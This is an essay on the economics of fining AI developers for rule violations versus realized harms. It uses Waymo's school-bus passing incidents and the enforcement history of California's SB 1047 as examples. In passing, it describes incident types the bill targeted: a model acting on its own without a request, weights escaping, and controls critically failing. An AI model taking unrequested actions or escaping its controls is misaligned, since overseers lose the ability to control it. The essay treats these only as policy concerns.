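# Penalizing AI developers for detected rule violations instead of realized harms

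## Penalties tied to violations, near misses or injuries

A government can use act-based or harm-based sanctions to encourage AI developers to prevent accidents. An act-based sanction penalizes a party for what it did, whether or not harm followed. A harm-based sanction, which can be a fine or an award of damages, applies only once harm has occurred. Road traffic law uses both. A driver who speeds past a school owes a fine even if the street is empty, and also faces a lawsuit if they hit a child. Economists have compared the two policies for decades. The comparison now has practical importance for AI because cameras and onboard logs in driverless cars can record many broken rules for every injury.

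On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, came out of a side street toward a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car had no safety operator aboard. It stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove away along the bus's left side. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice with which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation, describes the incident and lists no crashes or injuries.

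In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behavior to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The software has a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the system predicted what other road users would do, so it sometimes wrongly computed that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. By 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles.

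Under a purely harm-based policy, Waymo would owe no penalty for the Atlanta incident, since no child was hurt. Under an act-based policy, it would owe one for that pass and for every other pass that somebody detects. Austin, Texas, has an act-based penalty. The registered owner of a vehicle that passes a stopped bus owes $300, according to the school district's page *Bus Stop Arm Camera FAQs* (Austin ISD). The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in March that the district had issued 25 tickets to Waymo since the previous August. Waymo had paid every one on time, and its cars had struck no child near a bus, but they had kept passing buses. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into Waymo's software fix because most of the incidents reported to the agency dated from after the fix. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle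 enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). One could conclude from this record that $300 was far too little, that a fine was the wrong tool, or that a company whose cars hurt nobody owed nothing.

### When the law can step in

In a standard classification, *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) sorts legal tools by whether they take effect before an act, after an act, or after harm.

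Licensing applies before the act. A regulator can refuse to let a nuclear plant operate, or keep a restaurant closed until it passes inspection. Texas planned to require operators of driverless cars to get state authorization before carrying passengers, starting at the end of May 2026. Fines for breaking safety rules apply after the act, regardless of its outcome. In Shavell's example, a hotel that operates without the required sprinklers pays a fine whether or not it ever burns. Tort law applies after harm. It lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury for compensation, so it requires a victim, who usually has to start the case.

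Most regulation falls in the middle of this scheme. Shavell (2003) observed in a companion chapter, *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, that public authorities sometimes penalize harm itself, as with toxic spills, but that safety, environmental and many financial rules typically carry act-based sanctions. The usual form is the civil penalty, a sum that a public body charges for breaking a rule, without a criminal conviction. Austin's $300 penalty is an example. It does not go on the owner's driving record, and nobody can be arrested for failing to pay it.

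Some responses belong to more than one stage. In Shavell's basic model, one party chooses whether to commit one act. He noted that in more complex cases the law may prevent one act because of another, as when the police disarm someone who has brandished a gun but not fired it. Waymo's recall fits that description, as does the Austin district's November 2025 demand, which Waymo refused, that the company keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school.

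Software also makes it harder to define "the act." Every pass covered by the recall came from a defect that first appeared in a single release. A fine per pass treats each encounter with a bus as a separate act, although the developer made a single decision, to ship the update. For deterrence, the number of acts matters less than the total fine. If a release is going to produce 50 fined passes at $300 each, the developer should expect to pay $15,000 for shipping it and weigh that amount against the cost of more testing.

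### Four events that can trigger a penalty

In this debate, "violation" can cover both a missing report and a car driving at a child, so four triggers for penalties need to be distinguished. Waymo's record has an example relevant to each.

A process duty is a duty to test, document, publish or report. A developer can break one without its system doing anything dangerous. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, the company told the regulator the same day and filed its legally required crash report five days later, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). If Waymo had not filed the report, it would have breached a process duty however well the car had driven. The Texas authorization rules also impose process duties, requiring an operator to certify in writing that its vehicles can obey traffic law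 and to supply a plan telling emergency crews how to deal with them.

An unsafe act is behavior of the AI system itself that a rule forbids because it raises the risk of harm, such as driving past the Atlanta bus. It is not always obvious whose error caused the act. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, and it asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other passenger vehicles passed the same bus during that stop. When the fine falls on the registered owner, Waymo owes the same sum whether the error was in its code or was made by a contractor or employee.

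A near miss is an event that could have caused injury or damage but did not. Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), describes one in which a car drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, with the student still in the road. The car would have broken the same traffic rule if every child had already been on the sidewalk. Near misses also happen when no rule is broken. A car that brakes hard and stops a foot short of a child who ran into the street has had a near miss, but it probably responded correctly. A penalty triggered by near misses alone would therefore punish some good driving and leave much bad driving unpunished.

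Injury, the last trigger, can occur without a rule violation. The child in Santa Monica ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the Waymo car had been cautious enough, including whether it had kept to the speed limit. If the car broke no rule, an act-based sanction would not apply. Whether Waymo must compensate the child depends on which tort rule applies. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. A policy that penalizes violations could therefore penalize the Atlanta car, which hurt nobody, but not the Santa Monica car, while a policy that penalizes harm could do the reverse.

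### How large the fine should be

The basic formula for deterrence goes back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789, and Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the modern version. Let *h* be the harm an act causes and *p* the detection probability, meaning the chance that the authorities find a given violation or harm and trace it to the responsible party. The right fine is

*f* = *h* / *p*

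because the party then expects to pay *p* × (*h*/*p*) = *h*. If the harm is $1,000 and detection is 25%, the fine should be $4,000. Now give the party a precaution that costs $700 and would prevent the harm. Facing an expected fine of $1,000, it buys the precaution. Had the authorities set the fine at $1,000, the size of the harm, the expected fine would have been only $250 and the party would have saved its $700 and taken its chances.

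The formula is meant to make the party behave as if the harm were its own, not to stop every violation. Someone who thinks of a safety rule as a flat prohibition will find the formula too permissive.

In the school-bus cases, the probability of detecting a violation is unknown. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from a media report, not a complaint, and inferred from Waymo's mileage, about two million miles a week, that earlier incidents were likely. The first pass that Waymo later identified, through its own monitoring, drew no citation. Austin has put cameras on every school bus in the district, so the same software, behaving the same way, would incur very different fines there than in Atlanta.

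The analysis so far has assumed that the act always causes harm. In most safety problems harm is only possible, so the state can penalize either the act or the harm. In Shavell's example, an act causes $1,000 of harm one time in ten. The state can charge $1,000 each time the harm occurs, or $100 each time anyone commits the act. If detection is certain, the party expects to pay $100 per act under either policy, so it behaves the same way. This is also true when detection is imperfect, provided the fines rise to compensate. If the act causes harm *h* with probability *q*, and the state detects the party with probability *p*, a fine of *h*/*p* per harm costs the party an average of *q* × *p* × (*h*/*p*) = *qh* per act. A fine of *qh*/*p* per act costs it *p* × (*qh*/*p*), which is also *qh*. With detection at 25%, the fines in the example become $400 per act or $4,000 per harm.

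The table follows 1,000 such acts, on average, when the authorities detect a quarter of them.

| Policy | Fine with certain detection | Fine with 25% detection | Fines imposed | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine per act | $100 | $400 | 250 | $100,000 |
| Fine per harm | $1,000 | $4,000 | 25 | $100,000 |

Fines add up to the same total under both approaches, but act-based sanctions involve more of them. Garoupa and Obidzinski point out in *The Scope of Punishment* that, in the simple model, act-based sanctions punish more people than harm-based sanctions do for the same deterrence.

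The figures in the table also depend on acts and harms being equally easy to detect, which is seldom true. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the police may easily catch a driver who causes a crash but miss one who merely speeds, while inspecting an oil shipper's tanks may be simpler than finding a leak. Each policy therefore needs its own detection probability, *p*. If the authorities trace 90% of harms but only 1% of acts, the fine per harm falls to about $1,111 and the fine per act rises to $10,000. Act-based fines are small and frequent, as people often describe them, only when acts are reasonably visible. In this example, the fine per act is smaller than the fine per harm only if the authorities detect more than 9% of acts, a tenth of the detection rate for harms.

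The same arithmetic applies to Austin's $300 fine if we value the loss from a child's death at $10 million, purely for illustration, count no other harm, and assume detection is certain. The fine then equals the expected harm if about one pass in 33,000 kills a child. If the rate is one in 3,300, the fine should be $3,000.

### Where the equivalence fails

When the two policies deter equally, the choice between them is a matter of administrative convenience. *Act-Based Sanctions* (Obidzinski 2016) lists several conditions under which they do not: the offender has limited assets, dislikes risk, or can spend money on avoiding detection, or punishment is costly. Limited assets favor the fine per act, because a firm that could pay $400 may be unable to pay $4,000. Poor information favors the fine for harm, because a regulator that does not know *q* cannot calculate the fine per act but can usually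 measure a harm that has happened.

A firm fined only for breaking rules pays nothing for the injuries its cars cause while following them, whereas under strict liability it pays for those too. Polinsky and Shavell explain how this affects the amount of an activity that takes place. A firm that pays only when it is at fault will run its cars too many miles, because it pays nothing for the remaining risk of each extra mile.

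Applied to AI developers, the argument depends on four disputed points, one of which is whether penalties deter. The formula assumes that a party knows the odds and responds to them, and whether fining violations reduces injuries is an empirical question.

Another is gaming, which means improving the measured result without reducing the underlying risk. Safety rules mostly regulate a measurable proxy for harm, such as speed. The calculation above holds *q* fixed at one in ten, but a developer could steer its cars away from buses with cameras and toward buses without them, which would cut its fines and leave the children no safer.

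Detection bias is a difference in recorded violations caused by how closely parties are watched rather than how they behave. The formula can correct for a low *p* if the regulator knows it. It fails when *p* varies among developers and the regulator treats their records as comparable, because the developer that is watched most closely, or that keeps the most thorough logs, will look like the worst offender.

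Showing that the average fines are equal does little to settle which scheme is fairer. Of the 250 parties fined per act in the table, 225 hurt nobody. Under the fine per harm, two developers can ship equally dangerous systems, and the one whose car happens to hit a child pays $4,000 while the other pays nothing.

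## The case for penalizing violations before anyone is hurt

A developer that cannot pay the full penalty or damages for a harm is judgment-proof, so the threat of paying does not fully deter it. For example, a $4,000 fine for injuring a child does not fully deter a developer with less than $4,000 to lose. Very large harms can make even rich companies judgment-proof. The economic case for penalizing the act starts with this problem.

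### Firms that cannot pay for the harm

Shavell gives the example of a person who would gain 50 from an act that has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, twice the gain, so the law should discourage the act. If the state charges for the harm only after it happens, someone who owns 400 has a 10% chance of losing 400. His expected loss is 40, less than the gain, so he goes ahead. The charge deters only people who own at least 500, because 10% of 500 equals the gain. If the state instead charges 100 for the act itself, and always catches it, the charge deters anyone who owns at least 50.

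In general, if an act brings a gain of *b* and causes harm with probability *q*, a harm-based sanction deters only parties with assets of at least *b*/*q*. If every violation is detected and punished, an act-based sanction deters any party with assets of at least *b*. The first threshold is 1/*q* times the second, which is ten times in Shavell's example and 1,000 times for a harm that follows one act in a thousand. Harm-based sanctions therefore deter fewer parties when the harm is rarer.

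Suppose an AI developer worth $100 billion is about to release a model that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. Another $300 million of testing would remove the danger. The expected harm is $1 billion, so society would benefit from the testing. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so skipping the testing saves it $300 million and exposes it to an expected loss of only $100 million. A $1 billion fine for releasing the model untested would take 1% of the developer's worth and make testing the cheaper choice.

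How much a firm must own before liability persuades it to take a precaution depends partly on the tort rule. Suppose again that the harm is 1,000, and that a precaution costing 30 cuts its probability from 10% to 4%. Under strict liability, a firm pays for accidents whether or not it took the precaution, so the precaution saves a judgment-proof firm only 6% of its assets on average. The firm will take it only if it owns at least 500. Under negligence, a firm that takes the precaution owes nothing, so the precaution saves 10% of its assets on average, and a firm that owns 300 will take it. If a fine of 60 for omitting the precaution were certain, even a firm that owns 30 would take it. Insurance could in principle cover the losses a firm can't pay, but a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy full cover, since much of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on its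 victims.

Poor detection of acts can reverse the comparison. If the authorities trace 90% of harms but catch only 1% of acts, the harm-based sanction in Shavell's example deters anyone who owns at least about 556, while the act-based sanction deters only people who own at least 5,000.

Even a fine for the act can exceed what a firm owns. If the model in the example had a one in five chance of causing the damage, the expected harm would be $200 billion, twice the developer's worth. When a firm has few assets but could do great damage, Shavell proposes preventing the act, for instance with an injunction, a court order to stop. In such extreme cases, the argument from limited assets supports licensing and court orders more than fines.

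### How little a clean record proves

A regulator that waits for harm also waits a long time to find out which systems are dangerous. Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without killing anyone, and let *r* be the unknown chance of a death per mile. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest *r* that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

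(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *r*, ln(1 − *r*) is very close to −*r*, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A fleet has to go without a death for as long as it would take average drivers to cause about three.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Setting 3/*n* equal to that rate gives an *n* of about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles.

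Driverless Future argues that the RAND calculation should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people, and puts the figure at 291 million miles. Both figures are minimums because they assume no deaths. After a single death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. To estimate a fleet's death rate to within 20%, a regulator would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate.

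Less serious events provide evidence much sooner. The table applies the rule of three to Kalra and Paddock's figures for human drivers and converts the resulting distances into time at the two million miles a week that Waymo was driving in 2025.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time at two million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 2.6 years |
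| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 weeks |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | Under a week |

No real fleet will drive millions of miles without a crash, but a regulator can compare crash rates. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that covered roughly 50 million Waymo miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Over that distance, Waymo would have had about 64 crashes and human drivers about 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Average drivers would be expected to cause only about 0.5 deaths over the same distance, so a record of no deaths would have been almost no evidence that Waymo was safer.

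Waymo's fleet has since driven enough for its number of deaths to begin to be informative about its safety. It had covered 271 million miles without a human driver by September 2026, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026). But that total spans many versions of the software, and the rule of three assumes that the risk stays the same throughout. The release that made Waymo's cars pass school buses was in use for about three months, during which the fleet drove about 25 million miles, at two million miles a week. Average human drivers would have had roughly a one in four chance of causing at least one death over that distance. The passes had led to citations but no known collisions by the time of the recall, so a regulator that counted only injuries would have had no sign of the defect.

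The risk of a catastrophe is even harder to estimate from past harms. If developers released 1,000 AI models without a disaster, the risk per release could still be as high as 0.3%. Showing that it was below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 releases without a disaster. These figures also assume that every model is equally dangerous, but developers are trying to make each one more capable than the last.

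### Whether violations predict harm

A critic can reply that a regulator learns nothing about safety from a thousand violations unless violations lead to harm. The rate of harm from a given kind of violation is the rate of violations multiplied by *q*, the chance that one of them ends in harm, and counting violations measures only the first factor. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 96 recorded passes would establish how often a fleet passes stopped buses to within about 20%. But if nobody knows whether one pass in 3,300 or one in 33,000 kills a child, the estimate of deaths remains uncertain by a factor of ten, however many passes the cameras record.

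This objection is stronger against the size of a fine than against having one. A car that stops for a school bus, and stays stopped, cannot hit a child crossing in front of it, so ending the passes would remove that danger whatever the value of *q*, though the fix could create a new one, such as sudden stops in fast traffic. The regulator still needs *q* to set the fine and to judge whether the precaution is worth its cost. For speeding, it can estimate *q* from human drivers' crash records, though software may not run the same risk at the same speed.

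Violations can be misleading as a general measure of safety. Waymo's school-bus tickets, for example, would suggest that its cars injure more people than human drivers do. But Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that, by the company's own figures, its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Loupia adds that the gap was wider for pedestrians and cyclists.

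But a good average safety record can also hide a specific danger. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that safety involves much more than net failure rates, citing negligent driving and the transfer of risk from one group to another. A fleet could prevent hundreds of injuries on ordinary streets and still put children at bus stops at more risk than human drivers do. Bus violations are evidence about that danger, and the penalty for them should reflect only that danger.

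The link between violation and harm is harder to establish for general-purpose AI. California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was one attempt to write that link into law. It would have required developers to report "safety incidents" within 72 hours. According to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an event counted only if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways. The model could act on its own and not at a user's request, its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) could be stolen or escape, its controls could critically fail, or someone could use it without authorization to cause or enable critical harm.

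The word "demonstrably" addresses the critic's objection in principle, since an incident that did not raise the risk would not have counted. But it doesn't explain how anyone would show an increased risk of a kind of disaster that has never happened. The reasoning is straightforward for stolen weights, because a thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards. It is harder when a model takes an unrequested step during a task, because the step might be a harmless quirk or an early sign of something serious, and there is no data comparable to crash statistics to settle which.

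### Harms that nobody traces to the developer

A harm-based sanction also fails if nobody traces the harm to the party that caused it. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists the chance that the responsible party will escape suit as one of four considerations in choosing between tort liability and safety rules. The others are ability to pay, administrative costs, and whether regulators or private parties know more about the risk.

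A company can escape liability for a whole class of harm when the harm has several possible causes, as disease often does. Lung cancer, for example, may come from smoking, medical X-rays or chemicals from a nearby plant. Shavell (1983), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability*, analyzes what happens when courts hold a party liable only if the probability that it caused the harm is above 50%. Suppose a town would have 100 cancer cases without the plant and has 140 with it. The chance that the plant caused any particular case is 40 in 140, or 29%, so every patient loses in court and the plant pays nothing for the 40 cancers it caused. If it had caused 150 extra cases, the chance would be 60%, and the plant would pay for all 250, including the 100 it did not cause.

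Some harms from AI have the same structure. Suppose a model helps a fraudster write messages that take $20 each from a million people, and the developer could have prevented this cheaply. The total loss is $20 million, but no victim would hire a lawyer to recover $20, and few would learn that a model was involved. If the authorities trace 2% of such frauds to the developer, the deterrent fine for each traced fraud is 50 times the harm, or $1 billion. A small developer could not pay that, so poor tracing makes the problem of limited assets worse. Delay also worsens it, because a company may have closed by the time the harm appears.

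Better legal procedures can fix part of this problem without act-based fines. Class actions can combine small claims, the state can sue when victims do not, and a court could charge the plant 29% of each patient's losses. But these remedies still require someone to know the total harm and the plant's share of it.

The argument has little force for driverless cars, where harms are easier to trace than violations. Someone struck by a Waymo car knows which company to sue, and the company has a recording of the crash. The argument is strongest for misuse of general-purpose models, but many of the acts there are hidden too. A harmful answer in a private conversation may leave no more public trace than the fraud it assists. When both acts and harms go unnoticed, prevention may be the better policy. Shavell gives the example of a town that should fence its reservoir because it cannot catch the people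 polluting it.

### Harms that money cannot repair

Harm-based sanctions can deter firms from causing deaths even though the damages go to the family rather than the person who died. A firm that expects to pay heavily for a death has as much reason to prevent it as to prevent a repairable loss that would cost it the same amount.

Penalizing only realized harm can fail when a firm has misjudged the risk. If accidents are small and frequent, the firm pays, learns that its system is worse than it thought, and fixes it. After a catastrophe, there is no later chance to apply the lesson. A developer that believes its model is safe will also ignore the threat of a fine, however large, because it never expects to pay. Shavell gives a similar example of an insecticide that the state knows is carcinogenic but the user does not. The threat of a later penalty would do little to deter the user, so the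 state might prefer to restrict the insecticide, though it could also just tell the user about the danger. An AI developer often knows more than the regulator, and in that case the example is a better argument for requiring the developer to disclose test results than for a fine the regulator has to calculate.

Supporters of SB 1047 built much of their case on the danger of acting too late. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. It defined critical harm as disasters such as mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. "Let's not wait for something bad to happen," said its author, state senator Scott Wiener, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, pointed out that a law against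 terrorism does not stop a terrorist group from using a powerful model. Trying to jail someone afterwards is no help, Kagan said, "because then the train has already left the station," according to Transformer's *Wiener*.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank whose view the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, warned that AI progresses faster than governments make policy and that waiting for concrete harms "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late." Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered the complaint that technical standards for AI safety did not exist yet by saying that insisting on complete clarity would mean never legislating.

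In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig argued that if the risks are science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them, and if the risks are real, "it would be irresponsible to be underprepared." They treated compliance as almost free. But the California Chamber of Commerce expected high compliance costs, which companies would bear even if the danger never existed. The argument therefore holds only if the possible disaster is large and likely enough to outweigh those costs.

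Newsom (2024) agreed in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur." But he objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings, and he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science." That demand is reasonable where harms are frequent, but evidence about a disaster that may happen only once has to come from tests, incidents and near misses, and some of it will be ambiguous. A later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a warning from the *International AI Safety Report*, led by Bengio, that early measures might prove useless and that waiting for stronger evidence could "even make mitigation impossible."

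Before any harm occurred, SB 1047 would have mostly required developers to follow processes, such as writing a safety plan, following it, testing models and reporting incidents. A missed test is less directly connected to a disaster than passing a school bus is to a child's death, so the right fine is harder to calculate. The final amended text largely avoided that calculation by allowing a fine only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The fine for a first violation could be up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute.

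For a model that cost $100 million, the maximum fine would have been $10 million. If a violation had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $500 million of damage, and posed no imminent risk that the state could prove, the expected harm would have been $500,000 but the expected fine only $10,000. The developer would also have been liable for damages, but only up to what it could pay. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that it was "rather scary" to reserve serious fines for the aftermath of large harms. Before such harm occurred, the attorney general could still have asked a court to order a developer to fix a problem or stop, which Mowshowitz called "a high bar to clear."

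## The case for penalizing only the harm that occurs

The main argument for penalizing only harm is that regulators often can't work out the right fine for an unsafe act. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, usually know more about the risk than regulators do, and a harm-based penalty lets them use that knowledge to decide how to avoid harm.

### What the developer knows

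Suppose two developers are each about to release a model that could cause $100 million of damage. Developer A knows from its tests that the chance of this is 1%, and developer B knows that its chance is 10%. Either could remove the danger by adding a safeguard that costs $4 million. B should buy it, because its expected harm is $10 million, but A should not, because its expected harm is $1 million.

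Suppose a $4 million safeguard would prevent $1 million of expected harm from developer A and $10 million from developer B. A regulator that cannot tell the two apart might fine any developer without the safeguard $5.5 million, the average expected harm. Both would then buy it, although it costs A more than the harm it prevents. If the safeguard cost $7 million, neither would buy it, although B should. If the state instead charges $100 million for the damage when it occurs, A expects to pay $1 million without the safeguard and B expects to pay $10 million, so at either price B buys it and A does not, as they should.

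This result holds only if both developers can pay, the state always traces the damage, and each developer estimates its own risk correctly. If B wrongly believes its risk is 1%, it will skip the $4 million safeguard under the harm-based policy, whereas the fine for the act would have made B buy it. Garoupa and Obidzinski conclude that when people disagree about the chance of harm, the better policy depends on whether the enforcer or the average individual is better informed.

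Harm can also expose dangers that rule-writers never thought of. Suppose a model corrupts a hospital's records in a way that no safety standard mentions. The developer has broken no specific rule, so it pays nothing under an act-based policy, but under a harm-based policy it pays for the damage. A developer that expects this has a reason to look for dangers the rules don't cover. The regulator also learns what the system did and how much damage followed, though for rare disasters that evidence comes too late.

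### The cost of imposing penalties

Penalizing harms also requires fewer cases than penalizing acts. In the earlier example of 1,000 acts, a tenth of which caused harm, the state imposed 250 fines when it penalized acts and 25 when it penalized harms. If each case costs $200 to process, the totals are $50,000 and $5,000. When acts and harms are equally easy to detect, penalizing acts produces 1/*q* times as many cases, where *q* is the chance that an act causes harm. The harm-based policy is therefore cheaper to run unless a case about harm costs at least 1/*q* times as much as a case about an act.

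A case about an injury often costs much more than a ticket, because the parties argue about what caused the injury and how much it is worth. But if a ticket for illegally passing a stopped school bus costs $30 to process and one such pass in 3,300 injures a child, penalizing only the injuries is cheaper as long as an injury case costs less than $99,000. The state also doesn't have to pay to look for violations, for example by putting a camera on every bus.

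General-purpose models could generate far more violations than cars do. If people send a model a billion requests a day and it gives a forbidden answer to one in a million, it commits 1,000 violations a day. A regulator could penalize the release of the model instead of bringing 1,000 separate cases, but it would then have to judge how dangerous the whole model was, which harm-based sanctions don't require.

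### Six conditions that favor harm-based sanctions

Garoupa and Obidzinski's model yields six conditions under which penalizing harm is more efficient than penalizing rule violations. The model covers state penalties, not lawsuits by victims, and assumes that detection costs the same under both policies. Frontier AI developers meet some of the conditions much better than they meet others.

Harm-based sanctions work better when it is important for parties to learn about an act before they commit it. This is very important for AI because developers learn what a model can do largely by testing it. A developer that must pay for the harm its model causes benefits from testing it thoroughly, while one that owes a flat fine for releasing the model gains nothing from learning that it is safer or more dangerous than average. A regulator can require tests, but it can't easily tell whether the developer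 looked hard for problems.

Penalties for harm also work better when a party can still prevent harm after the act, because a party already penalized for the act itself can't reduce its penalty by being careful afterwards. This applies to a developer that runs a model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw the model. It mostly stops applying once the developer has published the model's weights. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that copies held by other people are outside the developer's control, so the bill's shutdown requirement did not apply to them.

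Another condition is that changing the law is expensive or difficult. SB 1047 took almost seven months to pass the legislature, and AI models changed a good deal in that time. The governor then vetoed it. A legislature can reduce the problem by delegating, as SB 1047 would have done by having a state agency update its computing threshold every year. The condition therefore holds better for detailed statutes than for rules an agency can revise.

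The condition that parties can pay for the harm they cause is met in ordinary accidents but not in the catastrophes that SB 1047 addressed. The condition that punishment is especially costly applies only weakly to fines, which mostly move money from a developer to the state. It applies more strongly to an order to delete a model, which destroys an expensive asset that many people may be using.

The remaining condition is that the parties know more, on average, than the government about the losses to society. Developers know more about their models, but a government may know more about how a terrorist group would use one or how well a power grid would withstand an attack. The average can also be misleading, because if nine developers judge their risks correctly and the tenth is badly overconfident, the tenth may cause the catastrophe.

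The conditions therefore favor harm-based sanctions for moderate harms from models the developer still controls. The case for relying on such sanctions is much weaker for catastrophes, or for models whose weights anyone can download.

### How SB 1047 came to require harm

Legislators had to choose between the two policies when they drafted SB 1047. The version Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), allowed fines without any harm. Developers could be fined up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. A developer that had spent $100 million could in principle have owed $10 million for reporting an incident late. The bill required harm, or an imminent risk to public safety, only for injunctions and other preventive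 orders. Fines still did not require harm when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered the bill on 18 June.

In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models, proposed replacing most "pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. Companies would choose their own precautions and share liability if inadequate ones led to a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that AI safety was too new for the state to know which precautions worked. Its own leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy, yet first applying it to a product launch still revealed many ambiguities. If a state agency prescribed the wrong methods, the whole industry might be stuck with them.

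Under Anthropic's proposal, the state could still have acted before any harm occurred if a developer failed to write, publish or implement a safety plan, if it made materially false statements about its plan, or if a catastrophic risk was imminent. The developer would have decided what went into the plan, but after a catastrophe the plan's quality would have helped a court decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

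Anthropic thought this should appeal to honest skeptics of catastrophic risk, who could choose not to guard against it "at their own peril," though other people would bear most of the risk.

In mid-August, Wiener accepted many of Anthropic's requests. The amendments dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state body to oversee developers, according to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care, and limited the main fines to cases of harm or imminent danger. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), based a developer's maximum fine on the cost of the computing power used in training, which is narrower than the cost of development. It still allowed four kinds of penalty even when no harm had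 occurred.

| Who would pay | Violation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Any violation that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% |
| Developer or its contractor | Silencing or punishing a whistleblower in breach of the Labor Code | The amount in the Labor Code |
| Operator of a large computing cluster | Breaking the rules on checking customers who could train a covered model | $50,000, then $100,000, up to $10 million for related violations |
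| Auditor | Breaking the audit rules, in most cases only if intentional or reckless | The same scale as for cluster operators |

The penalties for auditors who misrepresented their findings were themselves an August addition, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

The final text also no longer required harm for an injunction, so the attorney general could have sought one against a developer that had only skipped a required test. In February, the bill would have let the state fine a developer for a harmless violation but not get an injunction. By the end of August, it would have allowed an injunction but not a fine, apart from the exceptions in the table.

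Tech Policy Press' *California SB 1047 Watchdog or Lapdog* complained that pressure from the technology lobby had forced Wiener to "effectively erase" the bill's enforcement mechanisms. That is too strong, since a court could still have ordered a developer to comply. But such an injunction carries no fine for the past violation, so a developer that expected only an injunction could have waited until the state noticed the violation before spending money on compliance.

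On 21 August, a week before the final votes, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs," though it was not certain. It was still concerned about injunctions issued before any harm occurred, and about the mandatory audits. A state agency would have set binding rules for auditors, who would have judged whether developers complied with a law based on the vague standard of reasonable care. Anthropic feared that this could bring back some of the prescriptive enforcement it had opposed.

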